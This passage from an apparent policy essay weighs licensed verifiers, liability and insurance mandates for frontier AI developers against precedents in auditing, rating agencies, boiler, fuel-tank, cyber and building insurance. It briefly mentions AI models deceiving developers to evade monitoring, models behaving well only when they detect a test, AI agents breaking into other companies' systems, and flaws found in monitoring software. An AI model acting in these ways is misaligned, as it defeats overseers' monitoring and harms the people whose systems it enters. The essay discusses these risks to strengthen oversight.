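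Courts have disagreed about the certifier's responsibility. The EU's highest court ruled in 2017 that certifiers had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or read business records, but had to take all necessary steps once there was evidence that a device might break the rules. The court left the conditions for compensation to national law. Germany's highest civil court rejected the patient's claim that year, but accepted in a different case in 2020 that certifiers can in principle owe damages to patients. French courts contradicted one another before a Paris appeal court found TÜV Rheinland negligent in 2021, 11 years after the fraud came to light.

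The EU responded by tightening supervision. Certifiers now have to make a surprise visit at least once every five years, and experts from other member states help to assess the certifiers. The stricter rules also reduced the number of certifiers, because some gave up the work or failed to qualify, and those that remained couldn't recertify every device in time. So in 2023 the EU postponed its deadlines to 2027 and 2028, partly to prevent shortages of medical devices.

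### Whether a government would revoke an IVO's licence

Under the FRONTIER Act, an IVO loses its licence if models it verified turn out to lack adequate safeguards, unless it reported the problem and the developer ignored its advice. The Under Secretary doesn't have to wait for a disaster to make this finding, but if he relied on results alone, he would in practice have little evidence other than disasters.

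Suppose an IVO covers five developers, each with a 0.1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe per year if the IVO is competent and a 1 percent chance if it is lenient. The chance of five years without a catastrophe is 98 percent under a competent IVO and 78 percent under a lenient one. An official who initially thought the IVO equally likely to be competent or lenient would, after five such years, be only 56 percent confident that it was competent.

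A catastrophe would be stronger evidence, but it wouldn't be conclusive either. The bill allows some risk if a model's benefits outweigh it, so an IVO could argue that its judgment was reasonable and its client was unlucky.

The bill gives officials several ways to look for earlier signs. Developers would have to report serious safety incidents within 72 hours, including model theft and cases where a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring. IVOs would have to keep their supporting materials for at least five years and show them to the government on request, so officials could review them as the PCAOB reviews working papers. The Under Secretary could also order an extra assessment at any time to "reproduce or validate" an IVO's findings.

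With so few developers, the government could afford to have every important finding rechecked. But the bill sets no minimum number of rechecks. It also lets the Under Secretary tell the developer to obtain the recheck, in which case the developer might choose who does it. The rechecking firm would be another licensed IVO, which might want to embarrass a competitor or might judge it leniently, hoping for the same treatment later.

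Even with good evidence, the government might be reluctant to punish a large auditor. Arthur Andersen's clients left it after Enron, and its collapse reduced the number of large audit firms from five to four. Scholl writes that governments have since deliberately avoided destroying another one, to keep the market from becoming more concentrated. When KPMG admitted in 2005 to helping clients evade taxes, prosecutors agreed not to pursue a conviction if it paid $456 million and changed its practices. The accountants of the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX paid $745,000, a penalty that Scholl calls insubstantial.

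The market for IVOs would be much smaller. If three IVOs each covered two developers and one of them lost its licence, the other two would immediately have to take on 50 percent more work, using specialists who are already scarce. Section 5 sets no grace period for a developer whose IVO loses its licence, so the developer could be breaking the law through no fault of its own. Developers, and probably the White House, would press the Under Secretary to find the IVO's work adequate.

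The severity of the penalty makes this more likely. The bill requires the Under Secretary to revoke the licence after an adverse finding, and the fines in section 5 apply to developers, not to IVOs. An official who thinks an IVO deserves only a warning may avoid making the finding. The one-year ban on Standard & Poor's was easier to impose because it covered one kind of bond and competitors could still issue ratings. Regulations under the FRONTIER Act might add smaller penalties, such as a ban on new clients or a second IVO at the firm's expense.

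### What lawsuits could add

Lawsuits can go ahead even when the government is unwilling to act. Victims have their own reason to investigate, and a court can order a verifier to hand over its internal messages. Lawsuits matter most when the supervisor has become too close to the firms it supervises, or would be embarrassed by having licensed a bad one. The FRONTIER Act removes nearly all of these benefits by making IVOs immune from most claims over catastrophic harm.

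The sponsors had reason to worry that liability would drive verifiers away. The Dodd-Frank Act removed a rule that had protected rating agencies from lawsuits over ratings quoted in the official documents for a bond sale. In July 2010, three large and profitable agencies responded by refusing to let issuers quote their ratings rather than risk being sued. Sellers of bonds backed by car loans and similar debts had to include ratings in those documents, so new public sales stalled. Within days the SEC said it would let sellers leave the ratings out, and it later extended this permission indefinitely.

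A small IVO would have more to fear, since one lawsuit over a catastrophe could bankrupt it. It might refuse the riskiest developers, who most need checking, or fill its reports with so many warnings that nobody could use them.

A cap on damages would avoid much of this. Germany caps what the auditor of a listed company owes for ordinary negligence at €16 million, raised from €4 million after the payments company Wirecard collapsed. An American law could cap an IVO's liability at, for example, ten times its yearly fee from the developer, with no cap for recklessness. An IVO that earned $10 million a year from a developer would risk up to $100 million by approving it carelessly, if the IVO had that much money or insurance.

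Capped liability would still do little about the rarest disasters. If a careless approval had a 1 percent chance of leading to a successful lawsuit, the IVO's expected cost would be $1 million, far less than the $20 million it might lose by failing a valuable client. Liability would be more useful for smaller, more frequent accidents, such as an AI agent breaking into another company's computers. The bill's immunity doesn't seem to cover such accidents anyway.

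## Whether insurers inspect well and make their customers safer

An insurer that misjudges a customer has to pay the resulting claims, even if no licensing authority notices the mistake. This gives it a reason to inspect its customers and make them safer. But it can also protect itself without preventing accidents, by charging everyone more, excluding the worst risks or hiring good lawyers.

### Two views of insurers as regulators

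*Outsourcing Regulation* (2012), by the American law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue, makes the case for insurers. Trout quotes its argument that insurers do some of a regulator's work, because they have to judge which precautions are worthwhile, and some of a court's work, because they have to establish who caused the harm. Some insurers also pay for safety research or lobby for stricter laws. American car insurers, for example, lobbied for compulsory airbags.

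Once an insurer has sold a policy for a fixed premium, it profits from every accident it prevents before the policy expires, even though people buy insurance because accidents happen. If it can make customers safer, it can also offer lower premiums and win business from competitors.

Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz are more sceptical in *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance* (2022), though they accept that insurers sometimes reduce harm. Trout cites them for examples of insurers that charged too little to win customers, failed to cooperate with one another, or encouraged customers to tick boxes and hide information. Abraham and Schwarcz also argue that a deductible shouldn't count as a way for insurers to control customers, because it is only a part of the loss that the insurer doesn't cover.

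Competing insurers find it hard to cooperate because each would like the others to pay. Suppose research into safer AI agents would cost $10 million and reduce the whole industry's claims by $30 million. An insurer with a fifth of the market would save only $6 million, so it wouldn't pay for the research alone. An insurer that covered every developer would save the full $30 million, which is one reason Trout prefers a single specialised insurer.

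Car insurance provides evidence for both sides. Trout cites a study by Cohen and Dehejia that found strong evidence of moral hazard among insured drivers, and another, by Jin and Vasserman, of drivers who let their insurer monitor their driving in return for a possible discount. The drivers in the second study were already safer than average, and became 30 percent safer after agreeing to monitoring. Insurance can therefore make the same activity more or less dangerous, depending partly on how much the insurer can observe.

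### Fuel tanks in Michigan

Underground fuel tanks corrode, and a leak can contaminate drinking water. In 1988, new federal rules required tank owners, most of them petrol stations, to show that they could pay for leaks. Owners could buy private insurance of at least $1 million per leak or join a state fund that offered similar cover.

Michigan, Illinois and Indiana set up funds financed mainly by a small tax on fuel. Owners typically paid the state about $100 a year per tank, whether the tank was new or 40 years old. By the mid-1990s the funds in Michigan and Illinois had run out of money. Illinois raised its fuel tax to rescue its fund, but Michigan closed its fund to new claims, and from July 1995 Michigan owners had to buy private insurance.

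Yin, Kunreuther and White (2011), in *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort*, used this difference to test whether private insurers made owners more careful. The insurers gave owners a financial reason to take care. One large company's yearly premium ranged from $185 for a new double-walled tank to $1,850 for a single-walled tank more than 35 years old. Over 30 years, choosing a double-walled tank would save an owner premiums with a present value of more than $5,300, while the better tank cost at most about $3,000 extra. An owner with three 25-year-old tanks could save about $3,300 by replacing them a year early, while doing the work sooner would cost roughly $2,700. Under a state fund, neither decision would have saved any premium.

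The table shows how many sites per 100 reported a leak in an average year. It leaves out 1995 because Michigan changed its system halfway through that year.

| State | 1990–94 | 1996–2003 | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan (private insurance from 1995) | 6.51 | 2.56 | 61% |
| Illinois (state fund) | 5.23 | 2.82 | 46% |
| Indiana (state fund) | 3.62 | 1.84 | 49% |

Leaks fell everywhere, because federal technical standards were also forcing owners to upgrade or close old tanks. But Michigan's rate fell further than Illinois's, by about 1.5 leaks per 100 sites, or 23 percent of Michigan's original rate. Yin and colleagues estimate that the switch prevented more than 3,000 leaks in eight years and saved over $400 million in clean-up costs.

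About half of Michigan's extra improvement over Illinois came from sites that stayed open. They took many tanks out of service, and the number of tanks over 20 years old at a typical site stayed the same, while in Illinois it rose by 31 percent. The other half came from sites that closed. These had been more likely to leak, though the share of sites that closed was no larger in Michigan than in Illinois. Private insurance seems to have encouraged better care at the surviving sites and led some of the worst ones to close.

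Private insurance may not explain all of the fall in Michigan's reported leaks. Michigan began with older tanks and more leaks, so the federal standards may have helped it more than its neighbours. Private insurance also gave owners a reason to hide leaks, because a past leak added 10 to 20 percent to the premium. But concealment probably doesn't explain much of the fall, because state officials required a leak inspection whenever an owner removed a tank, and an owner who failed to report a suspected leak faced a fine of $11,000 a day. Nine other states later closed their funds, and Yin and colleagues hoped somebody would repeat the study there.

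The comparison also covers only part of Weil's claim. It is between private insurers and public funds that charged careful and careless owners the same, not between insurers and hired auditors. The insurers also didn't need much skill to set their prices, because they relied mainly on a tank's age, material, design and leak history, most of which an owner could prove with paperwork. An AI developer could just as easily document how much computing it used to train a model, but that figure is a better guide to how capable the model is than to how well the developer controls it.

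### Oil and gas producers in Texas

Texas offers a better test of the judgment-proof problem than fuel-tank insurance does. Fuel-tank insurance replaced public cover, whereas Texas introduced a financial guarantee for oil and gas producers, many of whom had had little or none. When a well stops producing, its owner is supposed to plug it with concrete. An owner with few assets can go bankrupt instead and leave the state with an *orphan well*. Yin, Pfaff and Kunreuther (2011), in *Can Environmental Insurance Succeed Where Other Strategies Fail?*, argue that fines can't fully deter small firms that can escape them this way.

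A 2001 Texas law required every producer to provide a bond or similar guarantee before renewing its yearly licence. The rule took effect in March 2002 and applied to each producer from its renewal month. The state regulator had assigned these months, so producers couldn't choose when the rule would apply to them. Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, could therefore compare producers that already needed a bond with similar ones that didn't yet.

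The rule drove many small producers out of business. According to Boomhower's *Online Appendix for “Drilling Like There’s No Tomorrow”*, the share of producers leaving the industry rose from 9 percent in the year before the rule to 15 percent in its first year, then fell to 6 percent. The share rose from 17 to 28 percent among the smallest fifth of producers and stayed at 7 percent among the largest fifth. The smallest four-fifths also cut their output by about 5 percent when the rule took effect for them.

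Producers leaving the industry then abandoned far fewer wells, with the total falling from about 16 a month to about three. The rate at which producers broke the state's rules fell by about 23 percent. The American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019) notes that small drillers committed noticeably fewer violations of water protection rules, while large drillers' record hardly changed. Some small drillers improved their practices, but many reduced production, and those with the worst environmental records left. Most of the lost production moved to larger companies with better records.

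This is good evidence that a financial guarantee can reduce harm by firms that couldn't pay for the damage, but weaker evidence that insurers are good inspectors. A company that issues a bond promises to pay if the producer doesn't, but it can then demand its money back from the producer. Like a lender, it therefore cares a great deal about whether its customer is solvent. It can reduce harm by refusing to deal with financially weak firms, without inspecting their wells.

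Frontier AI has few financially weak firms to remove, whereas the smallest fifth of Texas producers had revenue below about $27,000 a year. A similar rule might stop a poorly funded start-up from training a dangerous model, but it wouldn't by itself make OpenAI or Google more careful.

Texas has also not solved its orphan well problem. In 2019, 17 years after the rule took effect, Weatherly Oil and Gas filed for bankruptcy and abandoned several hundred wells, according to the Texas Observer's *Dying Oil Companies’ Parting Gift*. The Texas Tribune (2025) reported that the state had nearly 8,900 orphan wells and more than 150,000 inactive ones. More recent figures from IEEFA, an energy think tank, show that the cost of plugging orphan wells was still rising.

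One reason is that governments often require guarantees that are too small. The University of Michigan's Ford School of Public Policy estimates that plugging a typical well costs $22,000 to $180,000 and says that the guarantees states require are often too small to encourage companies to plug their wells. An AI mandate could fail in the same way if legislators set the required amount to suit developers.

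Companies can also shift liability to other companies. Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman found in *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners* that low-revenue wells often pass to low-revenue companies, and that the new owners are less likely to plug them. An AI developer might similarly give its riskiest work to a small partner. To prevent this, a mandate would have to cover whoever trains or runs the model and base the required amount on the danger rather than the company's size.

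A regulator might not enforce the rules against a company whose liabilities are very large. *Too Liable To Regulate* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2026) describes how officials avoid action that might force a mining or drilling company into liquidation, because taxpayers would then have to pay for the clean-up. If hospitals and banks relied on an AI developer's models, officials might be just as reluctant to shut the developer down when it lost its insurance.

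### Boiler inspectors

Steam boilers are a better example of insurers acting as verifiers. The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, founded in Connecticut in 1866, sold inspections and insurance together. Its inspectors could look for thin plates, cracks and faulty safety valves, and the company could refuse cover until the owner repaired them. Many owners valued the inspection as much as the insurance, since an explosion could destroy their factory and kill their workers. The German boiler association that grew into TÜV also combined inspection with insurance.

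Voluntary inspection still left many dangerous boilers in use. In 1905 an explosion at a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, killed 58 people. Massachusetts adopted compulsory boiler rules two years later, and American engineers published a national code in 1915. Insurers' inspectors later did much of the checking that these laws required.

The number of explosions the insurers prevented is hard to estimate, because owners who bought insurance may already have been more careful. But the arrangement lasted, and combined the insurers' financial interest with public rules that applied to everyone. Weil's plan would leave most of the detailed rules to the insurers.

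### Who paid Underwriters Laboratories

Both sides of the AI debate claim Underwriters Laboratories (UL) as a precedent, one because manufacturers pay for its tests and the other because fire insurers backed it at the beginning.

Insurers in Chicago supported UL from 1894, and their national association became its sponsor in 1901. Manufacturers soon began to pay as well, for tests and for the labels on approved products, and their fees seem to have covered most of UL's costs by about the end of the First World War. Insurers remained closely involved for decades. UL's testing business became a for-profit company in 2012 and sold shares to the public in 2024.

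For much of UL's history, then, manufacturers paid it while insurers oversaw it and relied on its results. This weakens Weil's contrast between an early UL paid by insurers and a later one paid by manufacturers. It also weakens the case for relying on licensed verifiers alone, because UL built its reputation among insurers that would lose money if it approved a faulty product, and manufacturers had little reason to pay for a label that insurers didn't trust.

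Something similar might work for AI even if insurers didn't do the inspections themselves. If a developer paid a firm such as Apollo for an evaluation but needed the report to satisfy an insurer, a lenient report would be less useful to the developer. The insurer would have to read the report critically, which would require some expertise of its own.

### Crash tests by car insurers

Weil also cites the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety as an example. American car insurers pay it to crash-test cars and publish ratings, and carmakers neither choose it nor pay for the ratings. Trout argues that insurers were well placed to set it up because three groups with 80 percent of the market could cooperate much more easily than hundreds of millions of drivers.

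The institute has been willing to embarrass manufacturers. In 2012 it introduced a test in which only the driver's-side front corner of a car hits a barrier. Only three of the first 11 midsize luxury cars received one of the top two ratings, and manufacturers began to redesign their cars. But in 2016 the institute ran the test on the passenger's side of seven small SUVs that had all earned the top rating on the driver's side, and only one earned it again. Some manufacturers had evidently strengthened only the side they expected the institute to test. Independent funding didn't prevent this, and AI evaluators will also have to vary their tests to keep developers from preparing for them.

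The institute is an awkward precedent for Weil, though, because it tests products whose makers are not the insurers' customers. Insurers cover drivers, so Toyota can't respond to a bad rating by taking its business to another insurer. In Weil's plan, the developer buys the policy and can switch insurers if it gets a bad rating. A closer equivalent for AI would be a testing institute funded by the insurers of banks, hospitals and other businesses that AI systems might harm. That would resemble a common fund, except that the contributors would lose money if the tests were too lenient.

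In his more recent article, Trout says that insurers contributed to a 90 percent fall in road deaths per mile driven during the twentieth century. He also credits them with helping to halve workplace injury rates between 1926 and 1945, after new laws had made employers clearly liable for injuries. Insurers probably helped in both cases, but so did better roads, medicine, machinery and government rules, and we can't tell from these long trends how much each contributed.

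### Directors' insurance

Insurers do much less when customers don't want supervision or when lawyers offer a cheaper way to reduce claims. Directors' and officers' insurance covers the people who run a company when shareholders or others sue them. Tom Baker and Sean Griffith found in *The Missing Monitor in Corporate Governance* (2006) that these insurers often did little that could seriously limit misconduct, even though they could save a lot of money by discovering fraud early or demanding better financial controls.

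One likely reason is that the managers whose conduct needs checking also help to choose the insurer. They may want insurance without outside supervision, so an insurer that insisted on supervising them could lose the customer to a less demanding one. Managers at AI developers might respond the same way if an insurer asked to observe their safety meetings or approve their training runs.

Trout cites research by Shauhin Talesh on insurance against claims by employees. Talesh found that insurers mainly coached employers on how to avoid being sued, and paid less attention to making workplaces fairer. A company can reduce its liability by keeping better records of its decisions, even if the decisions don't improve.

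### Cyber insurance

Schwarcz and Wolff rely on cyber insurance for much of their case against using insurers to regulate AI. Insurers have sold cyber insurance since the late 1990s. It should be a promising field for them, because break-ins are common and give them many claims to learn from.

In practice, cyber insurers were slow to reward good security. *Content Analysis of Cyber Insurance Policies* (Romanosky, Ablon and colleagues, 2019) examined policies and pricing rules that insurers had filed with American state regulators, and found that the size of the customer usually affected the premium more than its particular security controls. Insurers did ask about security, but their questionnaires recorded only what a company said it did. For example, a company could report a rule against weak passwords even if half its staff ignored it.

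Trout also cites Talesh and Bryan Cunningham, who reported in 2021 that insurers were making more use of data and new technology. They concluded that this had had a minimal and "largely symbolic" effect on what insurers did.

Insurers have sometimes made matters worse. According to Trout's summary of Schwarcz and Wolff, some insurers responded to a break-in by providing lawyers who stopped outside investigators from sharing their findings with the customer. The lawyers preferred not to have a written report because it could become evidence of negligence. This could save the insurer money on the current claim, but the customer learned less about how to prevent another attack.

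The same could happen after an AI accident. METR and Redwood Research investigated the Hugging Face attack at OpenAI and published what they found. If an insurer had been facing a $500 million claim over that attack, its lawyers might have advised OpenAI not to let the investigators in. The industry would then have learned much less from its most informative accident up to that point.

Trout accepts that this danger is serious and thinks only public policy can deal with it. He argues that laws forcing companies to disclose break-ins have left cyber insurers less room to hide them, so insurers now put more effort into prevention. The FRONTIER Act's 72-hour deadline for reporting serious incidents might have a similar effect, though a short notice to the government reveals less than a full investigation. Strict liability would also help, because an insurer would gain less by hiding evidence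 of carelessness.

He also says that cyber insurers have recently become stricter. They scan customers' systems continuously and now generally agree on a few controls that customers must have. These include multi-factor authentication, which requires more than a password to log in, and endpoint detection, which looks for signs of an attack on individual computers. Insurers can check both fairly easily. This is a real improvement on a questionnaire, but it came some 20 years after the first policies, which is longer than an AI insurer could wait.

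Trout adds that cyber insurance is now profitable, with claims low relative to premiums. This shows that insurers can protect themselves, but they might do so by charging more or covering less. To find out whether they also protect their customers, researchers would have to compare attacks on insured companies with attacks on similar uninsured ones, much as Yin and colleagues compared leaks in neighbouring states.

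### Conditions for effective inspection

These industries differ in several ways that affect whether an insurer can make its customers safer. The table is a rough judgment, because none of the studies compared all the industries.

| | Are losses frequent? | Are there proven safeguards? | Can an insurer check them? | Does the customer keep part of the loss? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fuel tanks | Yes | Yes | Easily | Yes, a deductible |
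| Steam boilers | Yes | Yes | Yes, by visiting | Yes, including disruption to its business |
| Cyberattacks | Yes | Some | Partly | Yes, including lost business |
| Managers' misconduct | Fairly | Few | With difficulty | The company does, but its managers may lose little |
| Break-ins by AI agents | Increasingly | Some | With good access | Only if the policy requires it |
| AI catastrophes | No | Few | With difficulty | Up to what the developer owns |

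Cyber insurance shows that frequent losses aren't enough to make insurers inspect well. Insurers received plenty of claims, and attacks hurt their customers too, but for years many insurers gave careful customers little discount or didn't check what customers told them. They began to require particular safeguards once they had agreed on some that worked and that they could verify. For AI, this suggests that an insurer's usefulness will depend heavily on the state of evaluation research, because insurers have a strong reason to use good tests but can only use those that exist.

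An insurer could help with some AI risks now by requiring a developer to test hacking agents in a sealed network, restrict which employees can copy a model's weights, and keep records of what its agents do. An engineer can check all of these, and insurers already know something about computer security. An insurer could also pay somebody to attack the developer's monitoring software. A METR employee found new vulnerabilities in part of Anthropic's monitoring software in only three weeks, and that much work would cost little compared with a $50 million premium.

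Trout finds that insurers work much harder to prevent losses among large commercial customers than among consumers and small businesses, because inspecting a large customer costs less relative to its premium. A frontier developer would be among any liability insurer's largest customers, so the insurer should be able to afford a thorough inspection.

An insurer has far fewer precautions to require against a model that hides its aims or behaves well only when it detects a test. Researchers study these problems but have no remedy as dependable as a double wall on a fuel tank. An insurer could raise the premium or refuse cover, which might slow the developer down, but it couldn't tell the developer how to make the model safe. It would also struggle as much as any other verifier to judge whether the developer's own solution worked.

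Developers also have less of their own property at risk than boiler owners had. A boiler explosion could wreck the policyholder's own factory, but an AI agent that breaks into a bank leaves its developer's data centre untouched. The developer may lose customers or face new regulation, but other developers will bear part of that harm. A mandate should therefore specify a large minimum deductible as well as a minimum amount of cover.

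The law can discourage inspection too. Trout notes that injured people can sometimes sue an insurer that performed safety services badly for a customer, so some insurers prefer not to offer any. Weil's proposal to make insurers liable for false risk assessments could have a similar effect if courts interpreted "false" broadly. An insurer might then put as little as possible in writing, or stop inspecting once it knew enough to set a price. Legislators could reduce this danger by punishing insurers for dishonest statements but protecting them from lawsuits over honest mistakes, since they would still have to pay their customers' claims.

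Long delays between carelessness and harm are also a problem. People who breathed asbestos dust in the 1950s and 1960s often didn't sue until decades later. By then, insurers couldn't change the responsible companies' behaviour by raising their premiums, and some of those companies no longer existed. The underwriter who had sold a policy too cheaply might have retired. Something similar could happen if a thief copied a model's weights this year and criminals used them in an attack three years later. The developer might have a different insurer by then, and the insurer that had overlooked the weak security might never receive a claim, depending on the policy's wording.

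## Whether developers could shop for a lenient insurer

Weil's plan would still let a developer choose and pay its verifier. The developer could get quotes from several insurers, compare their conditions, and sign with the one that seemed least worried. An insurer chosen this way would gain a client, as an auditor would, but it would probably have underestimated that client's risk.

The developer with a 10 percent chance each year of causing a $500 million loss would generate average claims of $50 million a year. Suppose three insurers each estimate that figure, and their errors are independent, with a standard deviation of $10 million. The lowest of the three estimates will average about $41.5 million, so an insurer that won the business by charging its own estimate would lose about $8.5 million a year on average. Economists call this the *winner's curse*, and experienced insurers add a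 margin to protect themselves from it. Weil points out that insurers lose money on claims if they charge too little and lose clients if they charge too much.

A lenient insurer pays for its mistakes only through claims. Someone has to file a claim, the insurer or a court has to accept it, and it has to fall within the policy limit. It also has to come while the insurer can still pay and the managers who approved the policy still have something to lose. A developer that wanted leniency would look for an insurer for which one of these conditions might not hold.

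### Price wars

Insurers sometimes knowingly charge less than they expect to pay out because they hope to raise the price once they have won the business. Auditors bid below cost for new clients for much the same reason. An insurer that charged the developer $25 million a year, half the correct price, would probably see no claims for five years and appear to have priced the risk well, while more careful insurers lost the customer.

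Most American states forbid insurers to charge inadequate prices, though insurers can often sell to large companies without filing their prices first. Such a rule would be difficult to apply to AI, because an official deciding whether a price of $25 million was too low would have to know how dangerous the developer was, and Weil wants to leave that judgment to insurers. A regulator without that knowledge could still require insurers to hold extra capital behind any policy for a risk with no record of losses, and could make them wait several years before counting the premiums as profit.

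A minimum price might also lead insurers to compete on leniency, as New York's garages did when the state fixed the price of an emissions test. The law should therefore also set minimum conditions, such as a yearly inspection and a right to monitor the developer between inspections. Insurers could add shared safeguards, as cyber insurers eventually did. Trout notes that the federal McCarran-Ferguson Act shields insurers from much of antitrust law, though not if they organise a boycott. They could probably agree on what a careful developer should do, but might break antitrust law if they all agreed not to insure a particular developer.

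### Late claims

An insurer that overlooks a developer's weak security may not have to pay if criminals steal model weights and use them in an attack years later. An *occurrence* policy covers harm that happens while the policy is in force, and a *claims-made* policy covers claims that victims make while it is in force. Under either of these common kinds of policy, the developer's insurer at the time of the attack would probably pay instead.

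Legislators could tie the compulsory cover to the date of the developer's carelessness, so that the earlier insurer would pay whenever the harm came to light. This would restore that insurer's reason to inspect properly. But the insurer would have to keep money in reserve for years, and insurers would argue about which year's carelessness had caused the harm. A time limit of, say, ten years would make the cover easier to sell.

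This rule would not affect an underwriter who approved a policy, collected a bonus and left. An insurer could hold back part of the bonus for five years and cancel that part if the policy went badly. British regulators already make banks defer some of their senior staff's bonuses, and a mandate could require the same of AI insurers.

### Agents who risk other people's money

The firm that inspects a customer and sets the price isn't always the one that pays the claims. A *managing general agent* sells policies on behalf of an insurer, which supplies the capital. Lloyd's of London is a market in which groups of investors called syndicates back policies. A *coverholder* there can similarly accept risks on behalf of one or more syndicates, according to Agent Insured EU's *Armilla and the Lloyd's Coverholder Model*.

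An agent who earned 15 percent of each premium would make $7.5 million a year from the developer at the correct price. If a competitor offered a lower price, the agent could cut its own to $25 million and still make $3.75 million, which is better than losing the client. The insurer it represents would then lose more than $25 million a year on average.

S&P Global reports that Testudo, a start-up that sells liability cover for generative AI through Lloyd's, can quote a price within an hour. It bases the quote on general facts, such as what the customer's business does and whose model it uses, and it tracks American lawsuits to see where liability is growing. This approach may be sensible for an ordinary business that uses a chatbot, but it would be useless as a check on a frontier developer.

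The remedy is to make the agent share the losses. The agent could pay the first 10 percent of each claim, or receive most of its commission only after several years of results. The insurer should also recheck a sample of the agent's files. A mandate could also require the insurer, rather than the agent, to approve any policy for a frontier developer.

### Insurers that could not pay

An insurer with little capital can offer a very low price because it has little to lose. Suppose an insurer with $100 million promises the developer $500 million of cover against a loss that has a 10% chance of happening. If the loss happens, the insurer loses its $100 million and the premium, and the victims don't receive the rest of the $500 million. The insurer would therefore break even with a premium of about $11 million, while one that could pay the full $500 million would need a premium of $50 million.

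A developer that bought insurance only because the law required it would prefer the cheapest policy. Competition would then favour the weakest insurers, and the winner would have less reason to inspect than an insurer that could pay the full $500 million it had promised.

Insurance regulators already address this problem by requiring minimum capital. Many American states also limit how much of its own funds an insurer can risk on one customer, often to 10 percent. Under that limit, an insurer would need $5 billion of its own funds to keep the whole policy, or it would have to pass much of the risk to reinsurers. Regulators can check whether insurers follow these rules without testing an AI model.

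### Policies that exclude the danger

A policy can have a high limit and still cover very little. An insurer could sell a developer $500 million of liability insurance but exclude any attack that an AI agent starts without instructions. The developer would still get its certificate, and the insurer could ignore accidents like the one at Hugging Face.

The law would therefore have to list the harms that a policy must cover and forbid exclusions that would undermine this coverage. It should also address cases where the developer breaks a condition of the policy. If an insurer could refuse to pay because the developer had switched off its monitoring software, victims would go uncompensated when the developer had been most careless. Many countries solve this problem in compulsory car insurance by making the insurer pay the victim first and letting it recover the money from the driver. The same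 rule for AI would give the insurer a strong reason to check that the monitoring software was on.

If the law requires broader cover, fewer insurers will offer it. A developer might then have no choice of insurer, which would prevent insurers from competing on leniency but could also leave the developer uninsured.

### Captives

A large developer could avoid outside insurers by putting $500 million into a captive, its own insurance subsidiary, and buying a policy from it. That would set aside money that victims could claim even if the rest of the company went bankrupt, but the developer would be inspecting itself. Trout adds that captives do nothing about industry-wide problems, and that smaller developers, which could not afford captives, might face extremely high premiums or go without cover.

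Forbidding captives would not be enough, because a developer can pay an independent insurer to issue the policy and then reinsure nearly all of it with the developer's captive. If the insurer passed on 95 percent of a $500 million policy, it would have only $25 million at stake and would mostly be earning a fee for the use of its name. The mandate should therefore not count any cover reinsured with companies connected to the developer. If the law required $500 million of cover, independent insurers and reinsurers would have to bear the risk on all of it.

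### Insurers that hire a company's auditor

Joshua Ronen, an accounting professor at New York University, developed *financial statement insurance* in response to Enron and similar scandals. His proposal would also have moved the choice of auditor to an insurer. In *A proposed corporate governance reform*, Ronen (2006) blames the scandals partly on the conflict of interest between auditor and client, and partly on investors' inability to tell how good a company's accounts are.

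Under his scheme, a company would buy insurance that compensated investors if they lost money because its accounts misrepresented the business. The insurer, rather than the company, would appoint and pay the auditor. The public would see how much cover the company had and the premium it paid.

Suppose two similar companies each buy $100 million of cover, but one pays $400,000 and the other pays $3 million. Investors would want to know why the second looked so much riskier. They would also notice if a company bought only $10 million of cover or used an unknown insurer. Publishing these details thus makes some kinds of shopping visible. But a low premium could mean either honest accounts or a lenient insurer, and investors would need to know the insurer's record to tell which.

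PropertyCasualty360's *Can Insurance Solve The Auditing Dilemma?* (2002) argues that an auditor working for the insurer would identify with the people who stood to lose from a failed audit. If so, the scheme would reduce unconscious bias as well as deliberate leniency. The article concedes that managers might become too cautious about forward-looking deals, but predicts that the system would find the right balance over time.

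In *Choosing Gatekeepers*, the law professor Lawrence Cunningham (2004) proposed a legal framework that would let companies try the insurance if their investors approved. It would replace the existing arrangement, in which investors rely on an audit and can sue the auditor. He saw the relation between state insurance law and federal securities law as a main challenge. For example, a state might allow an insurer to refuse a claim that federal law was meant to protect. An AI mandate could face a similar conflict if Congress required the cover and the states continued to regulate the insurers.

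Another objection is that an insurer has a reason to hide its past mistakes. If the auditor it pays discovers that last year's accounts were false, announcing this will bring claims against the insurer. An AI insurer would be in the same position if it found that a model it approved last year had already been stealing data. A duty to report such discoveries directly to the government would help.

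Financial statement insurance does not seem to have been tried on any scale. *Financial Statements Insurance* (2013) offered it as an alternative or a supplement to the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. *The Economist* called it "the most elegant solution" in 2014, in an article excerpted in NYU Stern's *Prof. Joshua Ronen on accounting reform* (2014), but it was still only a proposal then.

The scheme may have failed to catch on for several reasons. Sarbanes-Oxley had just given directors the power to choose auditors, so letting insurers choose instead would probably have required another change in the law. Managers had little reason to volunteer for stricter auditors and a published premium that reflected the insurer's view of their honesty. Insurers may also have feared having to cover a fraud as large as Enron's, which cost investors tens of billions of dollars. These obstacles don't show that the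 scheme would have worked badly, but they suggest that few AI developers would voluntarily accept an insurer's auditors, which supports Weil's case for making insurance mandatory.

### The NHBC and combustible insulation

Britain's National House Building Council (NHBC) combined insurance with inspection. It sold warranties on new homes, and its inspectors also approved buildings under the national safety rules, which is known as building control. Builders could use a different provider for building control.

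After a fire killed 72 people at Grenfell Tower in London in 2017, a public inquiry examined how the construction industry had approved dangerous materials. The Grenfell Tower Inquiry's *Phase 2 Report* (2024) strongly criticised the NHBC's treatment of K15, a combustible insulation made by Kingspan. The NHBC played no direct part in the tower's refurbishment, and builders had used little K15 there. But one NHBC manager reported that K15 was in use or proposed on every building over 18 metres that his team dealt with.

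In May 2014 John Lewis, an NHBC official, concluded that the NHBC could not justify continuing to accept K15 on such buildings. In June the NHBC told Kingspan that it would have to reconsider unless it received more test evidence by the end of the month. The deadline passed and the NHBC did nothing. Lewis told the inquiry that a change of position would have caused an uproar in the industry. He also thought it would have been futile, because local authority inspectors would have gone on accepting K15.

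The NHBC had meanwhile drafted industry guidance that newly allowed builders to justify a wall with a "desktop study", an expert's opinion based on earlier tests, without testing the wall itself. The inquiry called this irresponsible and found that the NHBC wanted to help developers justify products that broke the rules. The NHBC also understood that refusing K15 on tall buildings would have "significant commercial repercussions". The inquiry saw an "irreconcilable tension" between regulation and commerce in such a system.

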